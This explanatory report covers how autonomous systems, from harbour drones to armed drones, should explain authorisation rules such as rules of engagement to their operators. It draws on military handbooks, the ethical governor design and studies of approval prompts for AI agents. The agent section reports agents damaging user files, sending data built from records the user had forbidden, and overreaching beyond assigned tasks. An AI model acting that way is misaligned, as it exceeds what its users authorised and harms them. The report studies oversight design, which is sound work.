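# Explaining authorisation rules to human operators of autonomous systems

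## What does an operator need to know about an autonomous system's authority to act?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out some of its actions without a fresh human command for each. Examples include drones, uncrewed ships, driverless vehicles and some weapons. Most still have an operator, who supervises the system while it runs and can approve, stop or redirect it. Operator and system both work under authorisation rules, which set the conditions under which an action is allowed, forbidden or required. In armed forces, the main authorisation rules are rules of engagement (ROE), which are orders from a military authority on when, where and how its forces may use force or take other sensitive actions. An explanation of authorisation gives the rule and the facts that make a particular action allowed or refused now, and what would change that.

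Operators need such an account mostly when a system does something they did not expect, or does not do something they did expect. Suppose a patrol drone follows a suspicious boat for an hour and then turns back. It may have lost sight of the boat, run short of fuel, or reached territorial waters that its orders forbid it to enter. The operator should search again in the first case, send another drone in the second, and ask a higher commander for permission to enter in the third. They may have only minutes to work out which case it is. With weapons, the time can shrink to seconds, according to a warning from a September 2026 hearing in Washington reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

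### Perception, ability and authority

The drone's operator could be asking what the system perceived, what it is able to do, or what it has authority to do. Explaining authorisation means answering the third question, which even good answers to the other two leave open. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes dashboards that display part of an AI system's process or its conclusions. Such a dashboard might show why software classed an object as a tank, but the operator would still need to know whether the orders in force allow an attack on a tank in that place.

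An autonomous system may also be able to do things it is not authorised to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can run a whole mission by itself, but the operator must make the final decision on whether it attacks, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The article also describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones can presumably still recognise and hit a tank, but it is uncertain under the US directive on autonomous weapons whether they may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Better sensors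 would not resolve this, because the uncertainty is about what the original approval covers.

A system's authority to act usually depends on facts, many of which the system gets from its sensors. An explanation of authorisation therefore has to include some of what the system perceived, but only the part that the rule makes relevant.

### Permission, prohibition and obligation

A permission allows an action without requiring it. A prohibition forbids an action, and an obligation requires one. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) gives unclassified examples of each, which are useful because governments generally keep the rules for real operations secret. Rule 62 B permits shadowing named forces. Rule 50 A prohibits entering a named area. Under Rule 31 A, identification of a target "must be by visual means".

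Rule 31 A requires anyone who attacks to identify the target visually first, which makes it a likely source of refusals that puzzle operators. The handbook counts binoculars, telescopes and periscopes as visual means, but in neighbouring rules it lists thermal imaging and electro-optical sensors as separate methods. On a strict reading, a drone that can observe targets only through a thermal imager and a video camera could never satisfy 31 A, however high its software's confidence in the identification. An operator who did not know this might mistake the refusal for a fault in target recognition.

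Shipping provides a civilian example. Under the international collision regulations of 1972, when two power-driven vessels in sight of one another are crossing with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. The other, the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed. If the give-way vessel is clearly not taking proper action, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre. Once the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must do whatever will best avoid one. The stand-on vessel can pass through all three stages within a few minutes without anyone issuing a new order. In fog, when the ships cannot see each other, a different rule applies and neither has stand-on status. Someone supervising an uncrewed ship from shore who sees it hold its course towards another vessel needs to know which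 of these stages the ship's software has determined it is in.

### How rules of engagement come into force

National authorities issue rules of engagement (ROE), as do the governing bodies of international organisations such as the United Nations, with their members' agreement. ROE are guidance in some countries and lawful commands in others. Separate orders assign missions and give tactical instructions. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves a standing set of ROE and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues it. The set described in the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) took effect on 13 June 2005. Commanders tailor the standing rules to the mission, the place and the threat, a practice that *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) describes as current.

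The handbook by Cole and colleagues sorts possible rules of engagement into numbered groups, from self-defence (10 to 19) to operations in outer space (140 to 149), and divides each group into series with lettered options. In Series 23, on warning shots, for example, 23 A prohibits them, 23 B permits them near specified elements, 23 C permits them to compel compliance with specified instructions, and 23 D permits them without further conditions. The drafter picks an option and fills in any details marked "SPECIFY", such as a distance, a nationality or a type of weapon. Every set must include rules on individual self-defence, unit self-defence, the protection of others, warnings and the carrying of weapons, even if a rule is a prohibition.

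A measure listed in the menu has no force until it is put into effect through three kinds of message. A commander who wants a rule sends a request to higher headquarters, which replies with a message authorising or denying it. The commander then issues a message implementing whatever was authorised, with further restrictions if needed. Each message repeats the full list of rules in force, so a commander needs to keep only the latest one.

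Cole and colleagues work through an invented case in which a naval force is enforcing sanctions against a country called Alpha. Warships from neighbouring Bravo harass the force, and smugglers shelter in Bravo's territorial sea. The force commander requests rule 20 D, to use force against anyone who forcibly interferes with the mission, and rule 50 F, to enter Bravo's waters. Headquarters grants 20 D but refuses 50 F because the UN Secretary-General is about to take diplomatic action. The ships' sensors could not have detected that reason. The opening paragraph of headquarters' specimen reply mistakenly names 20 C as the newly authorised rule, although 20 C was already in force and the list below adds 20 D. A human reader would probably overlook the mistake, but software that took its rule numbers from the opening paragraph would not activate 20 D.

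Retained rules can also mislead an operator who knows only the list. Headquarters has authorised these rules, but they stay dormant until a specified commander activates them. In the Alpha case, the list includes rule 24 B, which permits disabling fire (shots meant to stop a ship without sinking it), with a note that the operation's commander retains it. An armed drone that did not fire because 24 B had not been activated would be behaving correctly, and its operator would need to know whose approval was missing. That approval may cover a single case, a period, an area or a whole mission.

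The other is the absence of a rule. The handbook takes what it calls a "restrictive" approach, in which commanders must assume they have no authority for a measure the ROE do not mention, beyond individual and unit self-defence. A system can therefore refuse an action without having any text to cite. The default varies, however. Ships and aircraft keep their ordinary freedoms of navigation and overflight unless a rule restricts them. The handbook also treats direct fire and observed indirect fire as permitted unless a rule restricts them, while unobserved indirect fire needs a rule to authorise it. Anyone who encodes a set of ROE for a machine has to enter these defaults along with the rules.

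### Law, policy and self-defence

The law of armed conflict is the international law that binds all parties in war. Rules of engagement (ROE) may narrow what it allows but never widen it. For example, the law forbids an attack that may be expected to cause harm to civilians excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander may go further and forbid any attack that would foreseeably harm civilian property. If the system refuses to attack, the refusal looks the same to the operator whichever rule caused it. But a higher authority can lift a policy restriction if someone asks in time, while nobody in the chain of command can lift a legal one.

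Under the handbook's model checklist for attacks, a refusal can have many separate grounds. The checklist has ten questions, in order, and six of them can end in the instruction "do not attack". The first question is whether the ROE or other orders authorise the attack, and the second is whether the target is on a no-strike or restricted list. Later questions cover the target's contribution to enemy action, the military advantage, expected civilian harm, alternative targets, precautions and warnings. An operator who sees only "do not attack" cannot tell whether to correct a map reference, look for another target or give up. Even a positive result is provisional, because the checklist ends with a duty to reassess if circumstances change.

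Self-defence falls partly outside this structure. Under the handbook, it covers responses to an attack (a "hostile act") or to the threat of an imminent attack ("demonstrated hostile intent"). The force used must be necessary and proportional, and the right applies in both peace and war. Specialists disagree about whether ROE can restrict it. *Rules of Engagement*, a textbook chapter, holds that they never do, and the US standing rules describe unit self-defence as both a right and an obligation of the commander. Cole and colleagues record that some nations let commanders limit it, and their menu includes a rule, 10 B, that permits only non-deadly force. In a coalition, whether ROE can restrict self-defence may therefore depend on which nation the drone belongs to.

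Trained soldiers have been confused about the boundary between self-defence and the law of armed conflict. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) blames imprecise definitions in several directives, including the 2005 US rules, for a widespread belief that self-defence is the legal basis for using force in armed conflict generally. A screen that shows only "permitted" will not correct soldiers or lawyers who mistake the legal basis for an action.

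Autonomous systems add further difficulties. The handbook lists several signs of hostile intent, such as aiming weapons or closing within weapon release range, but warns that no checklist is conclusive. It also ties self-defence mainly to people and units, and deals with property separately where no life is at risk. It does not address whether an uncrewed drone under fire counts as part of a unit defending itself or as the force's property, a distinction that could decide whether the drone may shoot back.

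### Approving and supervising

The form of supervision determines what an operator needs to know and when. With a human "in the loop", as academic writers call it, the system proposes each engagement and the operator approves it. This roughly matches what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while the operator watches and can intervene. The same system can work either way. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security points out that, according to the company's chief executive, forces have used it with an operator in the loop.

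An operator who approves each action needs to know the grounds for it beforehand. Without them, approval can become a formality. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a statement to UN experts in which the United States conceded this risk, saying that someone "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any. An operator who supervises the system cannot study the grounds for every action and needs them mainly for exceptions. Refusals are difficult to supervise because the screen shows the actions the system takes, but not those it considered and rejected, unless the designers chose to report them.

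Either kind of operator may override the system by stopping an action it would take or ordering one it has refused. Stopping an action by mistake usually does less harm than ordering one by mistake, although halting a ship's evasive turn can cause a collision. Ordering a refused action is riskier because the operator, like the system, may lack the authority for it.

### Situation awareness and calibrated trust

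Two ideas from the study of human performance describe what a good explanation should improve. The first is situation awareness, which the American engineer Mica Endsley divided in 1995 into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. In the patrol drone example, the drone is following its boat at 15 knots, one nautical mile short of the territorial limit. An operator who has noticed the drone's position and speed has reached the first level. An operator who also knows that a rule forbids crossing the limit has reached the second. At the third level, the operator works out that the drone will turn back in four minutes and can use that time to request permission or call another unit. An explanation that appears only after the drone has turned is too late to help the operator do this.

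The second idea is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how dependable the system is in the case at hand. Puscas describes over-trust and under-trust as inherent risks of working with autonomous systems and finds that AI makes both worse. Dependability can vary between tasks, so a drone may be excellent at detecting whether it has crossed a line on a chart but poor at assessing whether a fishing boat has hostile intent. A well-calibrated operator relies on the drone for the first assessment and checks the second, but can do this only if they can see which one a decision rests on. Dependability also depends on whether the system's rules are current, because a system that applies yesterday's rules without a mistake will still be wrong if headquarters changed them this morning.

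### Commanders, legal advisers and investigators

Commanders also use these explanations. A commander who requests a new rule must state why it is needed and what will happen if headquarters refuses. When a system refuses to act and names the missing rule, it helps the commander show why the rule is needed. The commander of a multinational force also has to know what each unit is authorised to do. In the handbook's sample table for four nations, one may fire warning shots only with permission from higher command, two may fire them freely, and the fourth may not fire them.

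Legal advisers help to draft the rules and check them against law and national policy. They have more time than the operator, and they need to determine whether a surprising result comes from the law, a policy choice, or a mistake in drafting or encoding. For this they need the complete chain of rules and facts, which would be too long for an operator with seconds to decide.

Investigators work after the event, when the rules may have changed and the sensor picture is gone, so they have to reconstruct which version of the ROE was in force at the time, what information the system had, and what the operator could see. According to Just Security, if the scattered tanks turn out to have been something else, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible. A record of the rule the swarm applied would not resolve that legal question, but it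 would show whether the drones stayed within the approval.

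## How does an explanation differ from a list of permissions?

A permission list shows what a system may or may not do in general, without accounting for current conditions. It is an obvious format to give operators, since commanders already receive their rules of engagement as a list. An explanation applies the same rules to one action at one moment. A small invented case without weapons illustrates the difference.

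### A drone at the edge of a restricted zone

A port uses an unarmed drone to watch small boats in its harbour. The drone works under these rules:

- It may follow a boat that has not answered a hail.
- It may not enter the restricted zone unless the duty officer approved entry within the last 30 minutes.
- It must stay at least 100 metres from swimmers.

The operator asks the drone to follow a boat heading into the restricted zone. The boat has not answered a hail. The duty officer approved entry 42 minutes ago, and the nearest swimmer is 150 metres from the drone. The drone stops at the edge of the zone.

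A permission list for this drone might read "following: if hail unanswered; zone entry: with approval; swimmers: keep 100 metres away". Every item is correct, but an operator who remembers the duty officer giving approval will probably conclude that the drone should have entered the zone. They may report a fault, or take manual control and fly the drone in without authority.

An explanation might read: "Zone entry refused. Approval lapsed 12 minutes ago. The duty officer can renew it. All other conditions are met." From the last sentence, the operator knows that one call to the duty officer will be enough to carry on. Without it, they might obtain a new approval and then discover that a swimmer was also blocking entry.

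The list fails partly because its wording is terse. If the port rewrote the item as "zone entry: with the duty officer's approval, valid for 30 minutes", the operator would know whom to call. They would still have to remember when the approval came and work out whether it had expired, all while the boat moved off. No rewording can supply the 42 minutes or the 150 metres, because a general list can't include facts about one moment. A designer could add a live mark beside each item, green when the condition holds and red when it doesn't, but that would already be turning the list into an explanation.

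At the boundary, the operator might ask any of these questions:

| Question | Permission list | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why may the drone follow this boat? | Only the general condition | The boat has not answered the hail |
| Why may it not enter the zone? | "With approval", which the operator thinks they have | The approval is 42 minutes old and the limit is 30 |
| What would change the answer? | Approval, with no sign that the old one has lapsed | A new approval, and nothing else |
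| Who can change it? | No answer | The duty officer |
| When would a new approval expire? | No answer | 30 minutes after the duty officer gives it |

The rule limits when the drone may enter, but doesn't specify whether a drone already inside must leave when the approval expires. Someone has to decide that before the drone flies. The other conditions have no set expiry time. The boat could answer the hail at any moment, and the drone must give way if a swimmer 150 metres away comes 50 metres closer. Nobody can tell the operator when conditions like these will change, so the operator needs to know how much margin remains.

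### Why, why not, how to and what if

Research on computer access control has dealt with much the same questions. Access rules determine who may open a file or use a service, and a person who is refused wants to know what to do next. Bonatti, Olmedilla and Peer built a mechanism that answers "why", "why-not", "how-to" and "what-if" queries about these rules. They designed it for users with no training in computer science or logic, to be used in trust negotiation, where two parties exchange digital credentials until the rules on both sides allow the transaction.

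All four queries make sense for the harbour drone. An operator who asks "Why may it follow this boat?" wants the rule and the fact that allow the action. An operator who asks "Why may it not enter the zone?" wants to know what prevents it, and the best answer is a contrastive explanation, which compares what the drone did with what the operator expected it to do. The answer to "How can it get permission to enter?" is everything that must hold before it may enter. The operator can also ask about an imagined situation, such as "What if the duty officer renews the approval but a swimmer comes within 90 metres?" In that case, the drone would still have to keep away.

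When only one condition fails, as here, the answers to "why not" and "how to" are almost the same. They differ when several conditions fail. Software that reports only the first obstacle it finds then gives a true answer to "why not" but leaves the operator unable to fix the problem.

The four questions do not include "Who can change it?" A "how-to" answer for the drone is "an approval less than 30 minutes old", and the operator learns whom to call only because the rule happens to name the duty officer. Military rules are often less clear about whom to ask. As the sanctions case from the *Sanremo Handbook* showed, the person who can activate a retained rule may appear only in a note attached to it. Whoever encodes the rules therefore needs to record beside each condition who can change it.

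Full answers can also be too long to read. Bonatti and colleagues used heuristics to remove irrelevant parts, and a layout that shows one line of reasoning together with its alternatives. Whatever method the software uses, someone has to decide how much of its reasoning to show the operator.

In later work on data protection, *Advanced Queries and Explanations*, Bonatti, Ioffredo and colleagues (2019) start instead from something a system has already done and search for the consent that allowed it. An investigator who sees in yesterday's log that the harbour drone was inside the zone would need that kind of search to look for an approval that covered it. The report also covers explanations of why one policy fails to comply with another, which is closer to a legal adviser's task of checking a port's drone rules against national law.

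Some types of explanation may teach people more than others. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami studied software that acts on what it senses about its surroundings. They showed more than 200 participants examples of a system's operation with different types of automatically generated explanation, then tested how well the participants understood the system. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust, while "why not" explanations led to lower understanding, although participants still performed adequately.

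This result is awkward for designers of refusal messages, because operators ask "why not?" when a system refuses. But the experiment tested whether people could learn how a system works in general from a series of examples, whereas the harbour operator already has the rules and needs to resolve one refusal. A "why not" answer could therefore be right for resolving the refusal, even if it is a poor way to teach the whole system. Stronger trust is also not necessarily well calibrated to the system's reliability.

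*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) models a system of rescue drones in which each drone has a role, and each role carries permissions that a human can change during the mission. In this model, an explanation must contain the key information the drone had when it decided, the decision itself and a rationale that a person can understand.

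One case in the paper came out of discussions with the US Navy. A drone normally flies home when its battery runs low. If it has found someone in the water and no other drone or rescue crew is near, the system switches that behaviour off, so that the drone lands in the water and serves as a beacon. A list on the operator's screen might then show "return home: off". An operator who did not know about the person in the water could easily switch it back on to save the drone. The paper is a design proposal that argues for explanations but does not measure their effect.

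### Permission screens on phones

Smartphones have provided a large test of bare lists. In the early 2010s, anyone who installed an app from Android's official store first saw a list of the permissions it requested, and could either accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 more. About 17% of participants in each study looked at the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory, 10 of 24 people did not know the list existed.

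People who read the permissions often misunderstood them. Each survey respondent answered three questions about what permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three completely right. One permission, listed under the large heading "Services that cost you money", let an app make phone calls. About 35% of respondents correctly chose "place phone calls", but 32% thought the app could charge purchases to their credit card. The short heading misled these respondents much as "zone entry: with approval" would mislead the harbour operator.

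The list gave no reasons, and eight of the 25 laboratory participants had at some time tried to find out what a permission meant or why an app requested it. Six of them found the answer in reviews. The list was still of some use, since five of the 25 could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. However, Felt and colleagues did not compare the list with an explanation, and people choosing a coupon app have less reason to concentrate than someone flying a drone.

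### Approval prompts for AI agents

Newer evidence concerns AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as editing files or sending email. Many stop and ask the user to approve an action. This is civilian work, mostly at a desk, but the user is in a similar position to an operator in the loop.

Approval prompts often omit what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

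Some users also read permission requests less carefully over time. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they suggest. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools separate what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user meant it to do, a distinction that a list of permissions cannot express.

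Anthropic, an AI company, measured the lapse directly in its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where the researchers had replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the figures to justify making that check the default, so it had an interest in the result, but the decline in refusals over a session fits what the surveyed practitioners reported about themselves.

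The testers could see the dangerous command and most approved it anyway, so an explanation attached to every routine action could also go unread. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts. People may think harder about a whole plan than about a single step, although they can also reject a plan just because they dislike the approach.

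*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a list against an explanation. In one of its scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool and the recipient are both approved, but nothing in the request shows that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows, which the user had said not to send.

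Eighty volunteers each saw one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rule. One interface gave only a short description of the action. Another added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original rule and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked them in a statement of what the action would do: the file came from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor.

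| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Rule and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Rule and linked consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Linking the facts seems to have helped further, but with only 20 people per interface, the estimate is imprecise. After statistical adjustment, the linked version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface, perhaps because one sentence is too short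 to explain a long chain of causes.

In the harbour, the log would correspond to a screen with the rules on one side and a list of timed events, including the duty officer's approval, on the other. Given time, the operator could work out the reason for the refusal from that screen. With the linked version, the operator has less to work out but must still make the final judgement, because Hossain and colleagues deliberately kept any verdict off the screen. A message that begins "refused, because" goes further than anything they tested.

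### What lists do well

Explanations take time and effort to read. In the same experiment, people took about twice as long with the linked version as with the short description, and reported a much higher workload. The short description was a prompt, not a permission list, but adding reasons to any screen gives people more to read. The 17-second difference may not matter to someone sending a file, but a boat travelling at 15 knots would cover about 130 metres in that time.

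A list also covers every rule, while an explanation covers only the rules that bear on one action. An operator who relied on explanations alone would learn about each rule only when it affected something the drone was doing or trying to do. This hardly matters with three rules, but with 40 it could leave large gaps in the operator's knowledge, and the operator would have no way of knowing where they were. A list also stays correct when a sensor fails. If the drone's camera misses a swimmer, the explanation will wrongly state that all other conditions are met, but the instruction to keep 100 metres away will still apply.

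Before a mission, there is little to explain because nothing has happened yet: no boat has ignored a hail, and no approval has grown old. But an operator who reads "zone entry: with approval" in the list of permissions can already make sure that the duty officer will be reachable. "What-if" queries can also help with planning, but only for situations that somebody thinks to ask about.

People can edit a list of permissions to set the rules, as well as read it to see what they are. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 academic proposals for AI agent permission systems and five commercial agents. Some of the proposals have the user pick from fixed options such as "always", "once" and "never". The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that showed little of its reasoning. They did let users revise their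 permissions later, an option the review rarely found in the academic proposals.

How much protection such a list gives depends on what people put in it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved actions one by one. In another, an AI model handled some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

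The people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. The groups differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot show why people approved so much. The 16 "never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to review them, but also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

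"Zone entry: with approval" is an "ask" rule. The operator learns from it that somebody will have to decide later, but gets no information to help with that decision. Yan suggests that, while people are choosing a rule, interfaces show them examples of the actions they will later be asked to approve. Before launch, the port could show a preview in which the drone follows a boat to the edge of the zone and stops because the approval is more than 30 minutes old.

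## How are rules of engagement written so that a machine can apply them?

Anyone who writes rules for a machine must first decide what it should do when no rule applies. The default can be "allowed unless forbidden" or "forbidden unless authorised". For example, the harbour drone's rules do not mention flying over moored ships, so the drone could cross them under the first default but would have to go round under the second. An operator who asks why it went round needs to know about the default, because there is no rule to cite.

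A single default rarely suits a whole set of rules of engagement (ROE). In the *Sanremo Handbook*, the default depends on the kind of action, so whoever encodes the rules has to set a default for each kind.

Computer access control software can report that it refused an action by default. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that checks each action of an AI agent against written policies. It returns "permit", "prohibit" if a rule forbids the action, or "default-deny" if no rule authorises it. A commander would seek an exception after "prohibit" and a new rule after "default-deny". But the prototype also returns "default-deny" after a timeout or an internal error, so someone could request a new rule because the software had crashed. Refusing an action after an error is also less safe for ships than for files,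 since a ship that does not turn may hit something.

### The harbour rules in logical form

Deontic logic is the logic of permission, prohibition and obligation. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in a "defeasible" version, in which one rule can defeat another. A set of laws consists of facts, rules and a list of which rules take priority. A defeasible rule, written with the arrow ⇒, holds unless a conflicting rule with higher priority also applies. P marks a permission and O an obligation, and a prohibition is an obligation not to do something. In a simplified form of this notation, the harbour drone's rules might look like this:

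| Label | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | hail_unanswered ⇒ P follow | The drone may follow a boat that has not answered a hail |
| r2 | ⇒ O not enter_zone | The drone must not enter the restricted zone |
| r3 | approval_current ⇒ P enter_zone | The drone may enter the zone if it has a current approval |
| r4 | swimmer_near_path ⇒ O not enter_zone | The drone must not enter on a path within 100 metres of a swimmer |
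| Priorities | r3 > r2, r4 > r3 | Approval overrides the ban on entry, and the swimmer rule overrides approval |

Rule r2 has no condition, so it always applies, and r3 is the exception to it. Without the priority r4 > r3, the rules would give opposite answers when an approval is current and a swimmer is in the way, and nothing would decide between them. The swimmer rule also needs a second copy to cover boats that the drone follows outside the zone.

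The 30-minute limit is not in the table. The logic handles only true-or-false statements, so other software has to compare the approval time with the clock. When the approval is 42 minutes old, the logic receives only the value "false" for approval_current, so rule r3 no longer applies and r2 stands. An explanation drawn from the logic alone could report that there is no current approval, but not that the approval lapsed 12 minutes ago, unless the encoder also stores the calculation. The log in Joshi and colleagues' prototype has a similar gap. It identifies the version of the policies in force, which investigators need, but records only the attributes' names and not their values.

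Rules r2 and r3 cover only entering the zone. If the port decides that a drone already inside must leave when its approval lapses, the encoder has to add a rule about being in the zone.

An encoded exception can also name the person who may grant it. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, an organisation forbids anyone to export regulated data, but a higher-priority permission lets an agent export it with a credential from the compliance authority, which the policy names. If r3 named the duty officer in the same way, the software could tell the operator whom to call.

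Translating four rules into logic is easy, but a real set of ROE has many more, along with notes, retained rules and defaults. *Disruption Opportunity*, from the American defence research agency DARPA, describes a programme to let people write permissions, prohibitions and obligations in English and have software convert them into logic, with ROE among the intended uses. In a briefing on the programme, *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, Grosof (2024) still treated fully automatic conversion as exploratory and asked "is it possible?" The trade outlet ExecutiveBiz reported that one contractor's partners had found that GPT-4 gave wrong answers and flawed explanations about rules full of exemptions and ambiguities. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about current ones. Translation mistakes are hard to notice, whether a person or software makes them,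 because the explanation will match what the machine does even though neither matches the order.

### The ethical governor

The founding design for weapons is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested in simulation in 2009. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It is named after the mechanical governor that kept steam engines within safe limits.

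The governor stores each rule as a "constraint", which is either a prohibition or an obligation. A logical form specifies when the constraint applies, and a short description and a detailed one explain it to people. An active flag switches it on or off, so staff can prepare a library of rules of engagement and activate only those a mission needs. The governor keeps constraints from the law of armed conflict in a separate long-term store, which the design protects with a two-key permission.

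When the control software proposes an attack, the governor takes these steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone".
2. It checks the active prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
3. It checks the active obligations and blocks the attack unless at least one of them requires it.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would keep civilian harm acceptably low for a target of that importance. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

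In one simulated test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside its kill zone. The governor blocked the attack and passed on the reason, a prohibition on engaging targets near cultural landmarks. Arkin planned a separate component, the responsibility advisor, to show the operator such reasons.

Keeping the text next to the logic makes it easy to produce a reason, but the two may not match, and in this constraint they don't. The logical form covers any identified target near a cultural landmark, while the detailed description prohibits only attacks on cultural property. An operator who read that description would be puzzled, because the drone had aimed at soldiers, not the cemetery. Only the short description, "Cultural Proximity Prohibition", suggests the actual rule. Somebody has to compare the text with the logic whenever either changes.

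The need for an obligation causes a different problem, because many ROE permit force without requiring it. The governor has no type of constraint for permissions, so an encoder would have to turn "may" into "must". In another test, the drone attacked a convoy under the constraint "Enemy convoys must be engaged". An operator who saw this constraint might think that calling off the attack would breach an order. If the commander had only permitted such attacks, the explanation would misstate the orders, even though it described the software correctly.

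### Checking a mission plan before launch

The governor checks one attack at a time, whereas the method in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) checks a whole mission plan in advance. The method uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them. It grew out of work with underwater vehicles at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

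In this method, a plan is a chart of goals, such as searching an area and then taking a sample. Each goal can end in three ways: the vehicle succeeds, fails for good, or detects that continuing would break a constraint. Because the third outcome is separate from failure, the plan can send the vehicle somewhere other than home when a rule stops it, and the operator can see at once that the vehicle has not broken down.

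The ontology records which goals each vehicle can carry out and which constraints it can recognise before breaking them. Software can then prove that no route through the plan lets a vehicle ignore a constraint, and that at least one route might achieve the goals. A constraint can require the vehicle to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

The proof depends on the vehicle's ability to recognise a coming breach, which the model assumes. The model might record that a vehicle can tell when it is about to enter territorial waters, but not how close counts as "about to". Brutzman and colleagues leave such details to text and diagrams for developers and commanders. An explanation based on the ontology could therefore include the constraint and the exit the vehicle took, but another part of the system would have to supply the distance to the boundary.

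Missing facts also cause problems, because the ontology's language, OWL, treats a fact that nobody has entered as unknown rather than false. This is sensible when a drone's radio has failed and it cannot tell whether a boat has answered, but less so when software is checking a plan for gaps. If every mission must have an approving officer and the plan names none, a person would see a mistake, but OWL may infer that an unnamed officer exists. OWL also does not assume that two names belong to two people, so if the rules allow only one approving officer and the plan names two, it may infer that they are the same person. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring another checking language to avoid these results.

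### Joining rules, intent and authority

Besides correctly encoded rules, an operator needs to know the commander's intent (what the mission should achieve) and who currently has authority over the vehicle. McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, argue that organisations almost always pass on rules, intent and authority separately, and that this is a common cause of failures of control. They propose combining the three in a language called RECITAL ("Rules of Engagement, Commander's Intent, and Transfer of Authority Language").

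The main example is a mine hunt. A drone from the American warship USS Coronado breaks down, and the crew borrows an experimental drone, RQ-X, from the USS San Diego. RQ-X can search for mines and neutralise them automatically, but the Coronado's operators do not know it well. They have to revise the plan and go through the rules of engagement again for a drone with different abilities. If the handover came in one message and the rules in another, the operators would have to work out for themselves whether a permission given to the San Diego still held. Today, most of this information is sent as free text, which software struggles to check.

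RECITAL is a conceptual model with a prototype display. It sets out which information belongs together, but someone would still have to encode the rule on whether RQ-X may destroy a particular mine.

### Systems out of contact

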